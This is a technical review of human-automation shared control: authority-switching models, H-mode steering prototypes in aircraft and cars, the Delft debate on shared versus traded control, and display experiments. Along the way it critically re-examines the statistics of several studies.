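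If the person has control, they should hand over only when the automation would save at least s + r, and the handover needs both partners to agree. If the automation has control, the person can try to override it, but the attempt succeeds only with probability p. The attempt costs s and brings an expected gain of pD, so it is worth making when D is at least s/p. The partners can also agree on a handover, which costs the automation r but is certain to succeed. This is better than an override when D is more than r/(1 − p). An override is therefore the best choice only between these two limits, and there is room between them only if

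p ≥ s / (s + r)

With s = 0.3 and r = 0.2, p must be at least 0.6. At p = 0.7, the person should override when D is between about 0.43 and 0.67, and the partners should agree on a handover when D is higher.

The published theorem seems to contain an error for lower values of p. At p = 0.3, it prescribes an agreed handover once D exceeds about 0.29. But that handover has a total cost of 0.5, so when D is 0.4, leaving the automation in control has a lower cost. The proof compares the agreed handover with an override but not with doing nothing.

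The meaning of p also changes between papers. In *Flip-Team*, it is the chance that an attempted override works, which depends on factors such as interface delays. In a companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), it is how likely the person is to use their authority at all, and Banik and Hovakimyan suggest alerting a person whose p is too low. The advice is sensible, but the formula doesn't fit this second meaning well. It counts s against the person whether or not control changes hands, which makes sense for a failed attempt but not for a person who never tried. If s applies only to people who actually override, p cancels out and they should override whenever D exceeds s.

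The simulated gains are modest. In a lane-keeping example, the worst-case cost under the switching rule was 18.65% lower than with the automation always in control, but only about 1% lower than with the person always in control. In the companion paper's simulation of a small drone descending to a set height, the rule gave a total cost of 40.5, against 43.2 for the person alone and 45.6 for the automation alone. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, not the 35% and 47% stated in the paper's conclusion. A simpler rule that brought in the person whenever the drone was too far off target had the highest cost, 55.3, which suggests that badly timed switching can be worse than none. Both papers modeled the person as a fixed controller, so no one had to notice a switch or recover from one.

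### Consent and negotiation

A gain-and-cost rule works smoothly if both partners estimate the same gain. If they don't, each may keep taking control back from the other. *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* calls this "conflict for control" and reports many cases from tests with robot operators. For example, an operator might take over to explore a side room, and the robot's software might treat the detour as poor driving and take control back.

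The earlier switching software that the same paper set out to improve assumed that the operator is willing to give up or accept control, and that whoever receives it can correct the problem. The consent scheme described in the first section drops the first assumption, since either side can refuse a trade. Another scheme has the two sides negotiate, each conceding more as time passes. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) motivates this kind of scheme by noting that an operator may refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre, and that the software may insist on a switch in a critical situation. The paper also proposes telling the operator why a switch happened.

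Consent takes time, however, and the robot keeps moving while a request waits for an answer. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), a review, describes transfer rules that account for this delay, the effort of coordinating and the quality of the decision. It suggests using them to decide when today's software agents should act, ask for information, seek permission or return control. A consent rule also needs a default for when nobody answers. If silence means refusal, an inattentive operator keeps control they aren't using, and if it means agreement, they can lose control without knowing it.

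### Proposing an action and carrying it out

*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) models a partner who suggests an action and leaves the decision to someone else, which neither α nor a switch can describe. It separates three steps: one partner proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and the result determines what happens. The evaluation depends on the current division of authority and on how much attention the person has available.

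In the version for robots, advice and authorisation both start with the robot proposing an action, which the person accepts with some probability ρ. If the person rejects it, they act on their own judgement. A person who accepts advice carries out the action themselves, whereas the robot carries out an action that the person authorises. Someone who says "yes" thinking they are accepting advice could therefore be surprised when the robot starts to move. A control-granting indicator would have to show what a "yes" will do as well as prompt for one. The model has a separate recovery behaviour for when the person isn't paying enough attention to evaluate anything.

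Shekhar and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a choice of three bridges. Left to itself, the robot picks a bridge worth about 120 points. A short-sighted person picks one worth 16.6. A third bridge is worth 132 if the robot proposes it and the person accepts. If the person refuses, they fall back on their own choice, so the value of giving advice is

132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ)

Advice is worth more than 120 only when the acceptance rate ρ is above about 0.90. It is worth 126 at a rate of 0.95 and 40 at a rate of 0.2.

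Shekhar and colleagues assume these acceptance rates, and the higher one looks generous. The person in the example has short foresight and so values the third bridge at 14.7, slightly less than their own choice. They would have reason to accept it only if paying attention made them look further ahead, which the model allows but which has not been confirmed with human participants. The calculation does show that leaving the final decision to a person can make the outcome much worse when that person often rejects good proposals.

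### What an indicator could be worth

Depending on the mechanism, a person can be wrong about α, the stiffness K, who is in control after a switch, or who will act after a "yes". *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) lists design flaws that cause mode confusion, including mode changes the user didn't command and a lack of feedback when the mode changes.

Two decision theory papers provide tools for putting a value on preventing such mistakes. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013) values displayed information with a model of what the user believes and does, using the monitoring of the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems as its example. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) treats the value of an alert as its expected benefit minus expected cost, including the cost of interrupting someone whose state of attention is uncertain.

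The same reasoning applies to a control-state display. Let q₀ be the chance that the person is wrong about who has control without the display, and q₁ the chance with it. Let L be the average cost of such a mistake, and c the cost of the attention the display takes. Without the display, the expected loss is q₀L. With it, the loss is q₁L + c. The value of the display is the difference:

V = (q₀ − q₁)L − c

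As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a player of the lander game is wrong about who is flying on 12% of landings without a label and 4% with one. Each mistake loses the player 50 points on average, and looking at the label lowers the memory task score by 1.5 points per landing. The label then gives a net gain of 0.08 × 50 − 1.5 = 2.5 points per landing.

The horse-and-rider argument against a label can be expressed numerically. Suppose the player has a stick that pushes back and is wrong on only 4% of landings without a label. If a label lowers this to 3%, its value is 0.01 × 50 − 1.5 = −1 point, so the player would do better without it. With these values, a label has to prevent at least three mistakes per hundred landings to be worth having.

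L also varies from moment to moment. If the player and the agent would fly the same path, a mistake about who is flying has no effect yet. The mistake is serious when they would act differently and there is little time to recover, as when the agent hands back control just above rough ground. An average over a session can hide a few seconds in which the label matters a great deal.

How much attention a notice demands depends on its design. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* contrasts a notice that appears and disappears by itself with one that covers the middle of the screen until the user dismisses it. In the lander example, a less demanding label that cut the attention penalty from 1.5 points to 0.5 would help as much as preventing two more mistakes per hundred landings.

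### Misread, ignored and over-trusted signals

The formula is only as accurate as its estimate of q₁, which depends on how people respond to the signal. The mechanisms above offer little help in estimating q₁, because the simulations model the person as a spring, a fixed controller or an acceptance probability, none of which responds to a label.

A player might misread "agent ready" as meaning that the agent is flying, and let go of the controls. The 2023 survey lists this kind of misinterpretation as a separate cause of mode confusion, so a badly worded label could make q₁ higher than q₀. The display would then do harm even if it took no attention.

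People can also ignore a signal. If the player in the first example notices the label on only a quarter of landings, the benefit falls from 4 points to 1. The attention the label takes may fall too, but not necessarily by as much, because a label can clutter the screen or distract the player without being understood. A player absorbed in the memory task is the most likely to miss both a change of control and the label.

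Over-trust is harder to include because it changes L. Players who rely on a label may stop checking how the craft is moving, so when they are wrong, perhaps because the label lags behind the switch, they notice later. Suppose the label still cuts mistakes from 12% to 4%, but each remaining mistake loses 150 points instead of 50. The expected loss per landing is 0.12 × 50 = 6 points without the label and 0.04 × 150 + 1.5 = 7.5 points with it, so the player scores worse on average despite making fewer mistakes.

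## Simulator tests of horse-mode and other shared steering in cars and aircraft

The formal models represented the person as a spring or a fixed controller, but simulator tests use real people, who can misread a signal, let go of the stick or dislike the system. NASA, DLR and the Technical University of Munich (TU Munich) collaborated on horse-mode prototypes in the 2000s, and researchers in Aachen later developed a version for cars. The tests described here had between 5 and 24 participants, and several were pilot studies, which are small trials to check whether a design works at all.

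### A stick that both partners can move

Like the 2006 aircraft concept, the prototypes use an active stick, which can push back. In DLR's car simulator, the driver controlled both steering and speed with a single active stick.

*Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update* (Goodrich, Schutte and Williams, 2011) describes a NASA prototype in which the automation can turn the aircraft only by moving the pilot's own stick. A pilot holding the stick therefore feels every command, and the aircraft follows the stick position that results from both partners' pushes. Engineers can set the automation's push anywhere from a hint to a dominant force, and the pilot can overpower a light or moderate push.

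### Moving between tight and loose rein

A NASA pilot goes from tight to loose rein by pointing the aircraft at a route on the display and pulling a trigger on the stick. If the pilot instead flies into line with the route, the automation joins it without a trigger pull. The pilot returns to tight rein by pressing a button, or by steering away and continuing to steer. When the automation is only holding a straight track, the pilot can change the track with a moderate push on the stick or take back control with a stronger one.

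Some of these changes could surprise a pilot. A pilot who happens to fly along a published airway might enter loose rein without meaning to, and one who pushes harder than intended might leave it. In both cases, control changes as a side effect of flying, so the pilot has no separate action to remember.

Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, in *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes* (2014), present the Aachen car prototype. It adds a third setting, secured rein, in which the driver can let go. A firmer grip on the stick gives the driver more control:

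| Mode | Grip | Division of work | Colour on the displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight rein | Firm | The driver steers, and the automation adds a little, for example 30% of the steering angle | Light grey |
| Loose rein | Light | The automation steers, and the driver chooses and adjusts manoeuvres | Blue |
| Secured rein | Hands off | The automation drives, on suitable roads only | Dark violet |

The grip sensor draws on a 2009 student project at TU Munich. Drivers have to press a button to enable switching modes by grip. The thresholds for entering and leaving a mode differ, so a grip near the limit doesn't flip the mode back and forth. Drivers can also press a button for the mode they want. In an emergency they can steer, brake or accelerate against the automation, which returns most of the control to them. If a driver presses the button for tight rein with no hand on the stick, the car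 warns the driver and holds back the change, since otherwise nobody would be steering.

Grip is an easy signal to learn, but it is ambiguous in the same way as arm stiffness. A driver may trigger tight rein when startled, or loose rein when relaxed, without meaning to.

The prototype signals each change as it happens. When the driver loosens their grip in tight rein, a faint arrow appears on the screen, pointing from "Tight Rein" to "Loose Rein", and the stick starts to vibrate slowly. A second arrow then appears and the vibration speeds up until a short burst marks the end of the change. If either partner cancels the change, the arrows retreat. If the driver has let go and the road no longer permits secured rein, the car sounds a warning because the driver can't feel the stick vibrate.

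Between mode changes, the screen shows the current mode by name and colour, with one symbol for the person and one for the automation. A projection on the windscreen shows the car's planned path in the same colour, so it is both a control-state display and a partner-input display. The three modes are positions on a scale that Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility*, drew as a continuous line from fully manual to fully automated. Dividing the line into named modes gives the display a definite state to show.

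Normally the automation starts a change of control only to give control back to the driver when it can't handle the situation, but it can also take control in an emergency. If the car approaches an obstacle fast and the driver does nothing, the stick clicks twice, vibrates and pushes away from the obstacle with growing force. In the last stage, the automation disconnects the driver's input and brakes or swerves by itself.

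Baltzer and colleagues tested the prototype with 20 people aged 19 to 34 on a simulated three-lane motorway. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their awareness of the current mode at 5.35 on average and their understanding of the changes at 5.3. They rated the division of control in loose rein as very comfortable, at 6.1. Baltzer and colleagues conclude that participants knew which mode they were in, but a driver who is wrong about the mode usually feels as sure as one who is right. The standard deviation for mode awareness was 1.93 points, so some participants must have given low ratings. The study had no comparison condition, so its results are pilot data on whether people liked the system and thought they understood it.

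### Ten drivers and one failure

Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, report the test that later writers on horse-mode driving cite most often against full automation. The test had only ten drivers, who steered along a winding 3.5 km road in DLR's simulator with four settings: manual, tight rein, loose rein and full automation. In tight rein, the stick nudged them towards the lane. In loose rein, it pushed much harder, and they only had to add some force in curves and to accelerate. Under full automation, they could take their hands off the stick.

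Drivers also did a visual search task on a monitor beside them. They completed an average of 6.6 searches when driving manually and 35.2 under full automation. Workload generally fell as automation increased, and the car kept more steadily to its lane. Frustration was low overall but was highest in loose rein, because one participant had trouble with how much authority the automation had.

At the end of each participant's last run, the automation failed in a curve and a warning sounded. All five drivers using full automation left the road, while all five in loose rein stayed on it, though some briefly crossed into the opposite lane. If the setting had made no difference, there would be a 1 in 252 chance that the five who left the road were exactly the five using full automation, so the result is unlikely to be luck, even with so few drivers.

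The actual explanation is less clear. Drivers in loose rein already had a hand on the stick and had been adding force in curves, whereas the others may have had to find the stick first. A further group that rested a hand on the stick while the automation did all the steering would have helped separate the effect of holding the stick from that of sharing the work. Flemisch and colleagues call the data preliminary and advise caution.

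Drivers in both groups received the warning sound, so those using full automation had a signal that something was wrong and still went off the road. They may have understood that they had to steer but had no time to do it. An indicator of who holds control can't help much when the driver needs several seconds to get ready and has only one or two.

### NASA's tests with pilots

NASA first checked whether pilots could use the system in rough air. Five pilots flew it in a motion-based simulator with turbulence, with cockpit motion, and with both. They rated it on the Cooper-Harper scale, a standard measure of how hard an aircraft is to control. Ratings were usually slightly worse in turbulence, but the pilots didn't find the difference objectionable. All five called the system easy or very easy to learn. *Piloted Evaluation of the H-Mode, a Variable Autonomy Control System*, apparently an account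 of the same test, concludes that the system may usefully complement or replace conventional interfaces. The pilots could compare it only with their past experience of conventional automation.

In 2006, Goodrich and colleagues planned to compare H-mode with manual control and conventional automation. *Towards an Improved Pilot-Vehicle Interface for Highly Automated Aircraft*, by Schutte, Goodrich and Williams, reports such a comparison with 24 private pilots. Goodrich and colleagues' 2011 paper outlines what seems to be the same experiment, so the two accounts shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The accounts are also internally inconsistent about the participants, whom the abstract describes as instrument-rated but the methods section describes as having 50 to 300 flying hours and no instrument rating.

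Each pilot spent 12 hours over two days training and flying routes around a fictitious island. In the manual condition they flew by hand, and in the fully automated condition they monitored a programmed route. In the horse-mode condition, the automation held each straight segment and released the aircraft at its end. The pilot then steered towards the next segment and pulled the trigger to return control to the automation. Pilots in all conditions also watched for dots outside the window and did sums.

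| Measure | Horse-mode | Comparison | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to notice a silent failure | 26 s | 117 s with full automation | Yes, as reported |
| Correct answers to questions about the flight | 67% | 62% with full automation | No |
| Self-rated awareness of progress along the route | 16.9 | 15.3 with full automation | Yes, narrowly |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 12.5 | 16.6 in manual flight | Yes |
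| Sums answered per minute | 4.3 | 3.4 in manual flight | No, though close |
| Pilots preferring it with all tasks combined | 16 of 24 | 7 for full automation, 1 for manual | Yes |

The most convincing result is that pilots preferred horse-mode even though they rated full automation as the least work, so they evidently wanted something other than minimum effort. The awareness results are weaker. Pilots felt more aware of their progress, but their answers when the screens went blank were only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance. Several of the analyses also treat repeated flights by the same pilots as flights by different people.

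The evidence for a difference in the time taken to notice the failure is weaker than it looks. The published statistics are consistent with eight cases in each condition, and the times under full automation had a standard deviation as large as their average. A test that allows for unequal spread between the conditions gives a p-value of about 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The failure also looked different in the two conditions. Under full automation, the aircraft kept turning in circles until the pilot noticed. In horse-mode, the pilot finished a turn, tried to hand over control, and found that the automation didn't take over. Requiring regular action was an advantage here because the pilot's routine exposed the fault, but this isn't evidence that pilots detected the failure through the feel of the stick.

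This horse-mode was also simplified. The automation flew the aircraft along each segment, and between segments the aircraft flew essentially as it did in the manual condition. The pilots were mostly trading control with the automation at each turn, so the results support frequent, simple trades at least as much as continuous sharing.

### Delegating whole manoeuvres

*Towards cooperative guidance and control of highly automated vehicles* (2014) compares horse-mode with Conduct-by-Wire, another way to keep the driver involved. In Conduct-by-Wire, the driver delegates manoeuvres to the automation through a specialised interface, so the two mainly cooperate on what the car should do next. In horse-mode, they also cooperate on the steering itself, through a stick or wheel that pushes back.

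The schemes overlap in loose rein. In the Aachen prototype, a driver in loose rein pushes the stick to the left to request a change to the left lane, and the automation carries it out. The software has to infer the manoeuvre from the push, and it shows the planned path on the windscreen so that the driver can correct a wrong guess. A dedicated manoeuvre interface should require less guessing, but a driver who selects a manoeuvre once doesn't get the continuous feedback on its progress that a moving stick gives.

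The 2014 article describes the pilot studies as showing good performance and acceptance. These results make both schemes plausible but don't show which is better. A fair comparison would need the same drivers to use both schemes with equally capable automation, on roads where the automation sometimes plans the wrong manoeuvre.

### The Delft debate

Horse-mode is a form of haptic shared control, and researchers disagree about whether cars should use haptic shared control at all. In classroom debates at Delft University of Technology over about ten years, David Abbink argued for it and Joost de Winter argued for traded control. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is a written version of the debate and starts from six pitfalls of automation.

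| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Abbink's case for sharing | De Winter's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of situation and mode awareness | People lose track of the road or of what the automation is doing | Drivers feel the automation's intentions and limits | Forces are sometimes too weak to feel |
| Deskilling | Manual skill fades without practice | Drivers keep steering | Physical guidance can hinder learning |
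| Unbalanced workload | Long idle periods end in sudden overload | Drivers always have something to do | Systems on sale add warnings, which raise workload |
| Behavioural adaptation | People use up the safety gain, for example by speeding | Designers can anticipate it | Drivers went faster with shared steering |
| Misuse | People trust the automation too much | Constant involvement discourages overtrust | Serious crashes are rare and have several causes |
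| Disuse | People switch off useful automation | Drivers can correct it without switching it off | Opposing forces annoy drivers, who then switch it off |

Abbink thinks drivers should stay physically involved in driving as long as they are responsible for catching the automation's errors. Traded control works in airliners because pilots have extensive training, strict procedures and usually more time to react. De Winter answers that drivers make many errors, and that keeping them involved allows those errors to continue. Since people die on the roads for reasons as ordinary as distraction and running red lights, he considers it a moral duty to give automation control wherever it can handle the driving.

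### The claims against the data

Shared steering brings modest gains in routine driving. In a 2017 simulator study by Melman and colleagues, drivers on a narrow road were on average 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with shared steering and 8.7 cm without it. In a 2015 study on a wider road, the distance was 14 to 16 cm with two kinds of haptic guidance and 23 cm without guidance.

Abbink cites an experiment in which a driver and automation steering together kept the lane better than the driver alone or the same automation with the driver's hands off the wheel. He takes it as evidence that the pair is better than either partner alone. But the guidance forces were deliberately small, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pair would do better than automation built to drive alone.

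De Winter is right that shared steering doesn't prevent behavioural adaptation. Drivers in the 2017 study went faster with it, averaging 113.3 km/h compared with 105.7 km/h without it. The increase disappeared when the system reduced its guidance above a set speed, so designers seem able to prevent this if they look for it.

There isn't enough evidence to tell whether drivers lose more skill when they share control with the automation or when they trade it back and forth. In a 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues, people learned to keep a model plane on target and then stopped practising for a year or two. They were worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. That suggests steering skill returns quickly, though 15 minutes is far too long for someone taking over in a curve. Researchers would have to follow drivers using each method for months or years to compare them.

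Abbink relies on the DLR test with ten drivers for evidence about failures. The debate describes the failure as silent, but the original paper reports a warning sound. The debate also says that drivers sharing control recovered easily, although some of them had crossed into the opposite lane. De Winter objects that total failure at the start of a curve is very rare. This matters for estimating how many lives sharing control would save, but it doesn't weaken the finding that drivers with a hand on the stick recovered and the others didn't.

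De Winter bases his main figures on a 2020 simulator study by Bhardwaj and colleagues in which the automation steered around a pedestrian. He assumes that the automation works in 99% of emergencies and steers into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. Per 1,000 emergencies, he then expects 10 collisions with automation alone, 55 with strong haptic guidance and 228 with weak guidance. The figure of 10 follows directly from the assumed failure rate, because the researchers programmed the automation to avoid the pedestrian every time it worked. The calculation also starts once an emergency exists, so it leaves out any emergencies that the automation or an inattentive driver caused.

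Abbink would leave last-moment braking and swerving out of the debate, because no driver relies on such systems for ordinary driving. De Winter accuses him of using a definition to exclude a counterexample. Abbink seems right that this is a separate question. The figures are a good reason to let automation make a last-second swerve without the driver's help, but they are little evidence about who should steer during the ordinary driving before it.

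In 2022, Bastiaan Petermeijer, the debate's third participant, and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on a test track, using the same automation in both schemes. The automation guided a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off. With shared control, they steered further away from the parked car while the automation stayed on and pushed against them. Drivers preferred shared control despite the opposing force. This result concerns only preference in a single manoeuvre, but it counts against the prediction that opposing forces would make shared control the more annoying scheme.

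The disagreement about mode awareness is the most relevant to displays. Abbink expects continuous forces to keep drivers aware of what the automation is doing. De Winter notes that a driver who follows the intended path closely, or holds the wheel loosely, may feel nothing and not know whether the system is on. This is the steady-stick problem again. Volvo's Pilot Assist, a lane-keeping system that steers through the wheel, also has status lights. Petermeijer finds Abbink's claim plausible but says it lacks enough evidence, since drivers can keep their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else.

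### When to share and when to trade

Petermeijer proposes, as common ground, that the right form of control depends on the surroundings. In simple surroundings, the automation can warn drivers well in advance, so traded control is suitable. His example is a Mercedes-Benz system from 2021 that drove on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h and gave drivers 10 seconds' notice. In moderately complex surroundings, drivers should share control so that they can correct errors at once. In the most complex, such as crowded city centres, they should drive manually.

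He presents this as a hypothesis. How often the automation fails and how much warning it gives are probably better variables than "complexity", because the same street can be hard for one car and easy for a later one. Abbink himself accepts that traded control is best once manufacturers are willing to take responsibility for the automation. He and de Winter therefore disagree less about the eventual goal than about how soon cars will reach it and what drivers should do until then.

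De Winter and colleagues cite only a few studies that directly compare sharing control with trading it. Far more research covers takeovers from automation. They cite one review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over and another of 189 studies of takeover warnings.

### Separating the label from the stick

None of these tests can isolate the effect of telling people who holds control. When DLR's drivers went from loose rein to full automation, the forces, the work left to them and the need to hold the stick all changed together. The Aachen prototype gave every participant the same combination of arrows, colours, vibration and a projected path. NASA's pilots had the same flight displays and warnings of approaching turns in all three conditions, which made the comparison of control schemes fairer but meant that the experiment couldn't measure the effect of the displays.

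To isolate the effect of a label, an experiment would show it to only some participants and keep the stick, the forces and the rules for changing control the same for everyone. It would also have to stop the simulation and ask participants who they thought was in control, instead of relying on their ratings of their own awareness.

Participants in these studies practised beforehand, so they knew what the signals meant. Van Baelen, van Paassen and colleagues report that an earlier design, which vibrated the stick to warn pilots that they were nearing the aircraft's limits, brought no improvement the first time pilots met an emergency, though it may have helped them learn. A touch signal may therefore need explaining before it is useful, and a written label might work better for people who have never used the system.

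Drivers who change cars face this problem repeatedly. Weiser, Preutenborbeck and colleagues (2025), in *From Human Computer Interaction to Human Systems Migration*, plan simulator studies of what happens when people move to a car with more automation, less automation, or the same amount with a different interface. Their simulator includes the software that managed changes of control in the Aachen prototype. In early trials, a member of the design team will act as the automation so the researchers can try different signals before programming them.

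## Experiments that change what people are shown about who holds control

Few experiments change what people are shown while keeping the automation and the controls the same. Several of those that do vary a display of something other than who holds control, such as the partner's plans or commands, so they provide only indirect evidence about the effects of showing who holds control.

A display can also improve one outcome without improving others. If the lander game shows a label reading "agent flying", the player may know who is flying but still take over too late. Or the player may take over earlier but fly as many landings as before, and score no better because reading the label interrupts the memory task. Knowing who is in control, the timing of a handover, the amount handed over, the team's performance and the player's workload are therefore five separate outcomes, and measuring one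 gives little evidence about the others.

### The lander experiments

The lander game with a memory task is an experiment from the Florida Institute of Technology. Momose, Weekes and colleagues (2023) built it on Moonlander, a game whose code is public. Their paper, *Patterns of Effective Human-Agent Teams*, appeared in the extended abstracts of CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Researchers often publish early work in these abstracts.

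Momose and colleagues expected high- and low-scoring teams to use the controls in different patterns. They also expected the difference to be easier to see with interfaces that made the player more aware of the situation. They call the preliminary results inconclusive, although the two groups did use the controls differently.

That difference can't show that a better display led to better teamwork, because it comes from sorting players by their scores. Suppose skilled players press the controls 10 times per landing and unskilled players 30 times, whatever is on the screen. If half of each group sees a label, players with and without it both average 20 presses and have the same average score. The best and worst teams still differ by 20 presses, even though the label has no effect.

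A poor landing may also cause heavy use of the controls, rather than result from it, because most players will press the controls more when a landing starts to go wrong. Players who are busy steering also have less attention for the memory task, and memory accuracy is part of the score that defines a high-performing team, so some link between steering and score is built into the measure.

To find out what an interface does, researchers would have to assign it at random and compare everyone who had it with everyone who didn't, before sorting anyone by score. The prediction about patterns being "more evident" is harder to test because it concerns the gap between good and bad teams with one interface, minus the same gap with another. If the groups are the same size and the players equally variable, this estimate has twice the uncertainty of a simple comparison of two interfaces, so it needs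 four times as many players to be as precise. An inconclusive result in an early study is therefore unsurprising.

Momose continued this work in his doctoral project, completed in 2024, with experiments that looked for a "sweet spot", the pattern of interaction that makes a team perform best. The idea came from social physics, which studies human behaviour through patterns in large records of activity. High- and low-performing teams again interacted differently. Momose concluded that interface design could help people interact better with agents, and he offered preliminary design guidelines. His conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison between high- and low-performing teams has the same weakness as before.

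If handing over an intermediate amount of control works best, the average amount that people hand over is a poor measure of a display's effect. Suppose 20 presses per landing is best, and one player makes 5 while another makes 35. A good display might bring both to 20. The average would still be 20, so researchers who recorded only the average would find no effect, even though both players now flew better. They would have to measure how far each player is from their own best level, which requires estimating that level first.

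Momose also proposed classifying human-machine teams by how much the members depend on one another and by how the system uses their inputs. The second feature affects how accurate a label can be. "Agent flying" can be exactly right if the software picks one partner's thrust at a time, but if the lander adds the two partners' thrusts, the label is never quite true while the player is pressing a key.

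The 2023 paper cites the DLR driving test in which ten people steered on tight or loose rein, so its writers knew of horse-mode. But its summary describes the interfaces only as ways to raise situation awareness. Neither that summary nor the summary of the 2024 work mentions reins or an indicator that grants control. The tasks in these experiments are close to the question, but the experiments are not evidence about a control-granting indicator or horse-mode.

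### Hiding, showing or feeling another operator's commands

In the horse-and-rider argument, a rider needs no sign because they can already feel through the reins what the horse is about to do. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested part of this idea at the University of Michigan by asking whether someone watching an operator can judge the operator's aim better when they also feel the operator's commands.

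The operator used a joystick to make a cursor follow a moving target. The joystick set the cursor's speed rather than its position, so pushing it right made the cursor drift right for as long as the push lasted. The joystick therefore showed where the cursor was going before it got there, whereas someone who saw only the cursor would have to wait for it to move.

The advantage can be put in a formula. A common model of human tracking says that the operator pushes the stick in proportion to the gap between target and cursor. Someone who knows the push can work back to the target:

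estimated target = cursor position + (command / gain)

The gain is how strongly the operator responds to a gap between the cursor and the target. Gilbert and colleagues set it so that a gap of 1 cm produces a speed of 4.3 cm per second. If the cursor is at 10 cm and the operator commands 8.6 cm per second, the estimated gap is 2 cm, which puts the target at about 12 cm. This estimate is slightly out of date because the model gives the operator a reaction delay of 0.14 seconds. In a simulation, the estimate had about 30% less error than using the cursor's position alone.

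Ten people aged 20 to 26 then tried it. Each watched a screen with three moving targets and one cursor, and pressed a key to say which target the operator was following. The operator, played by an experimenter, saw only one target, which switched from time to time among the three paths. In one condition, the participant's joystick stayed still. In another, a metal bar linked it to the operator's, so the participant could see it move. In the third, the participant also rested a hand on the moving joystick and let it guide the hand.

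| | Commands hidden | Commands seen | Commands felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the right target selected | 86.6% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Delay in following a switch | 0.61 s | 0.56 s | 0.49 s |
| Operator's own tracking error | 1.15 | 1.57 | 1.45 |

Participants were significantly more accurate when they felt the commands than when they saw them, by about three seconds in a 90-second trial. This was the only significant difference between any two conditions, and the overall test of accuracy only just reached significance, with a p-value of about 0.0498 against the usual limit of 0.05. Feeling the commands was not significantly better than having no access to them, which is the comparison that matters most to a designer deciding whether to add such a display. Participants were less accurate when they saw the commands than when the commands were hidden. They followed a switch soonest when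 they felt the commands and latest when the commands were hidden, but Gilbert and colleagues report no significant difference between the delays.

The result is hard to interpret because the operator did not track the target equally well in every condition. The operator tracked less well when the bar joined the joysticks, since the bar added weight, and a resting hand added some resistance. The operator's tracking was closely correlated with the participant's performance (0.87). Participants in the felt condition scored slightly higher than those in the hidden condition even though their operator tracked less well, so the experiment may understate the benefit of touch. But the operator tracked somewhat better in the felt condition than in the seen one, which could account for part of the significant difference.

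The visual condition was also weak. Participants had to watch a physical joystick as well as four moving objects on a screen, and some said they ignored the joystick or found it distracting. Participants had practised with the hidden and felt versions but not the seen one. An arrow attached to the cursor, where they were already looking, might have worked much better. The experiment is evidence that feeling a joystick works better than looking at it, but not that touch works better than vision in general.

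Participants said that touch made them more confident in their choices. Their accuracy was in line with their confidence in this experiment, but a display that raised confidence more than accuracy would be a risk in a real cockpit.

In the terms used for lander displays, the moving joystick is a partner-input display: it shows the operator's command but gives no information about authority. Participants knew throughout that the operator had full control, and they had no way to take over. The formula depends on this knowledge, because a partner's aim is harder to infer when two partners' commands mix in unknown proportions.

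Like these participants, a pilot on loose rein has a hand on a stick that something else is moving. The result modestly supports the idea that the pilot can feel where the automation is heading. It doesn't support the idea that the pilot can feel who is in charge, because no participant had to work that out. Gilbert and colleagues planned to replace the human operator with a motor, which would give every participant the same operator. If participants could also take over, the experiment would test when they choose to do so.

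### Six displays in a missile game

Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, gave players much more power. Players defended cities by shooting down missiles. An agent aimed the crosshair, but players could immediately override it by moving the crosshair themselves. Moving clouds hid some of the missiles, and 30% were not heading for a city. The agent made the wrong decision 20% of the time, either by aiming at a harmless missile or by ignoring a dangerous one.

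The 180 players took part online in six groups of 30, each with a different display. Every player played without help, with the agent alone, with the display alone, and with both. In principle, this design can separate the effect of the display from the effect of the agent.

| Display | What appeared on the screen |
|---|---|
| Threat shapes | A red triangle on missiles the agent judged dangerous, a green shape on the others |
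| Priority numbers | A number on each missile, for the order in which to shoot |
| Threat prioritisation | Red squares, larger and more solid for more urgent missiles |
| Missile paths | Lines showing where the missiles were heading |
| Agent's plan | Lines joining the targets in the order in which the agent would aim at them |
| Performance graph | How well the team was doing, and whether it was improving |

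None of these is a control-state display. The agent's plan comes closest to a partner-input display, although it shows what the agent will do next rather than what it is commanding now. The players didn't need a label showing who was aiming, because the agent gave way whenever they moved the crosshair.

The experiment is unusually relevant because it measured handover directly, by how long players controlled the crosshair. However, the published results and discussion contradict each other. According to the results, players who saw the agent's plan left more of the aiming to the agent than players who saw threat shapes, missile paths or threat prioritisation. According to the discussion, the simpler displays, which include these three, increased reliance on the agent compared with the plan and the performance graph. The sections also conflict on trust. Players who saw threat shapes trusted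 the agent less than players who saw its plan according to the results, but more according to the discussion.

The statistics also overstate the evidence. The researchers compared two groups at a time using a test whose statistic, U, counts pairs made up of one member from each group. Two groups of 30 can form only 900 such pairs, so U can't exceed 900, but the values for handover run from 2,030 to 2,246. The analysis must therefore have counted each person more than once, probably once for each of the two difficulty levels, as if they were different people. With 30 people per group, the largest of these differences would have a p-value of about 0.01, not the published 0.0004. A p-value of 0.01 isn't convincing after correcting for the 15 possible comparisons among six groups.

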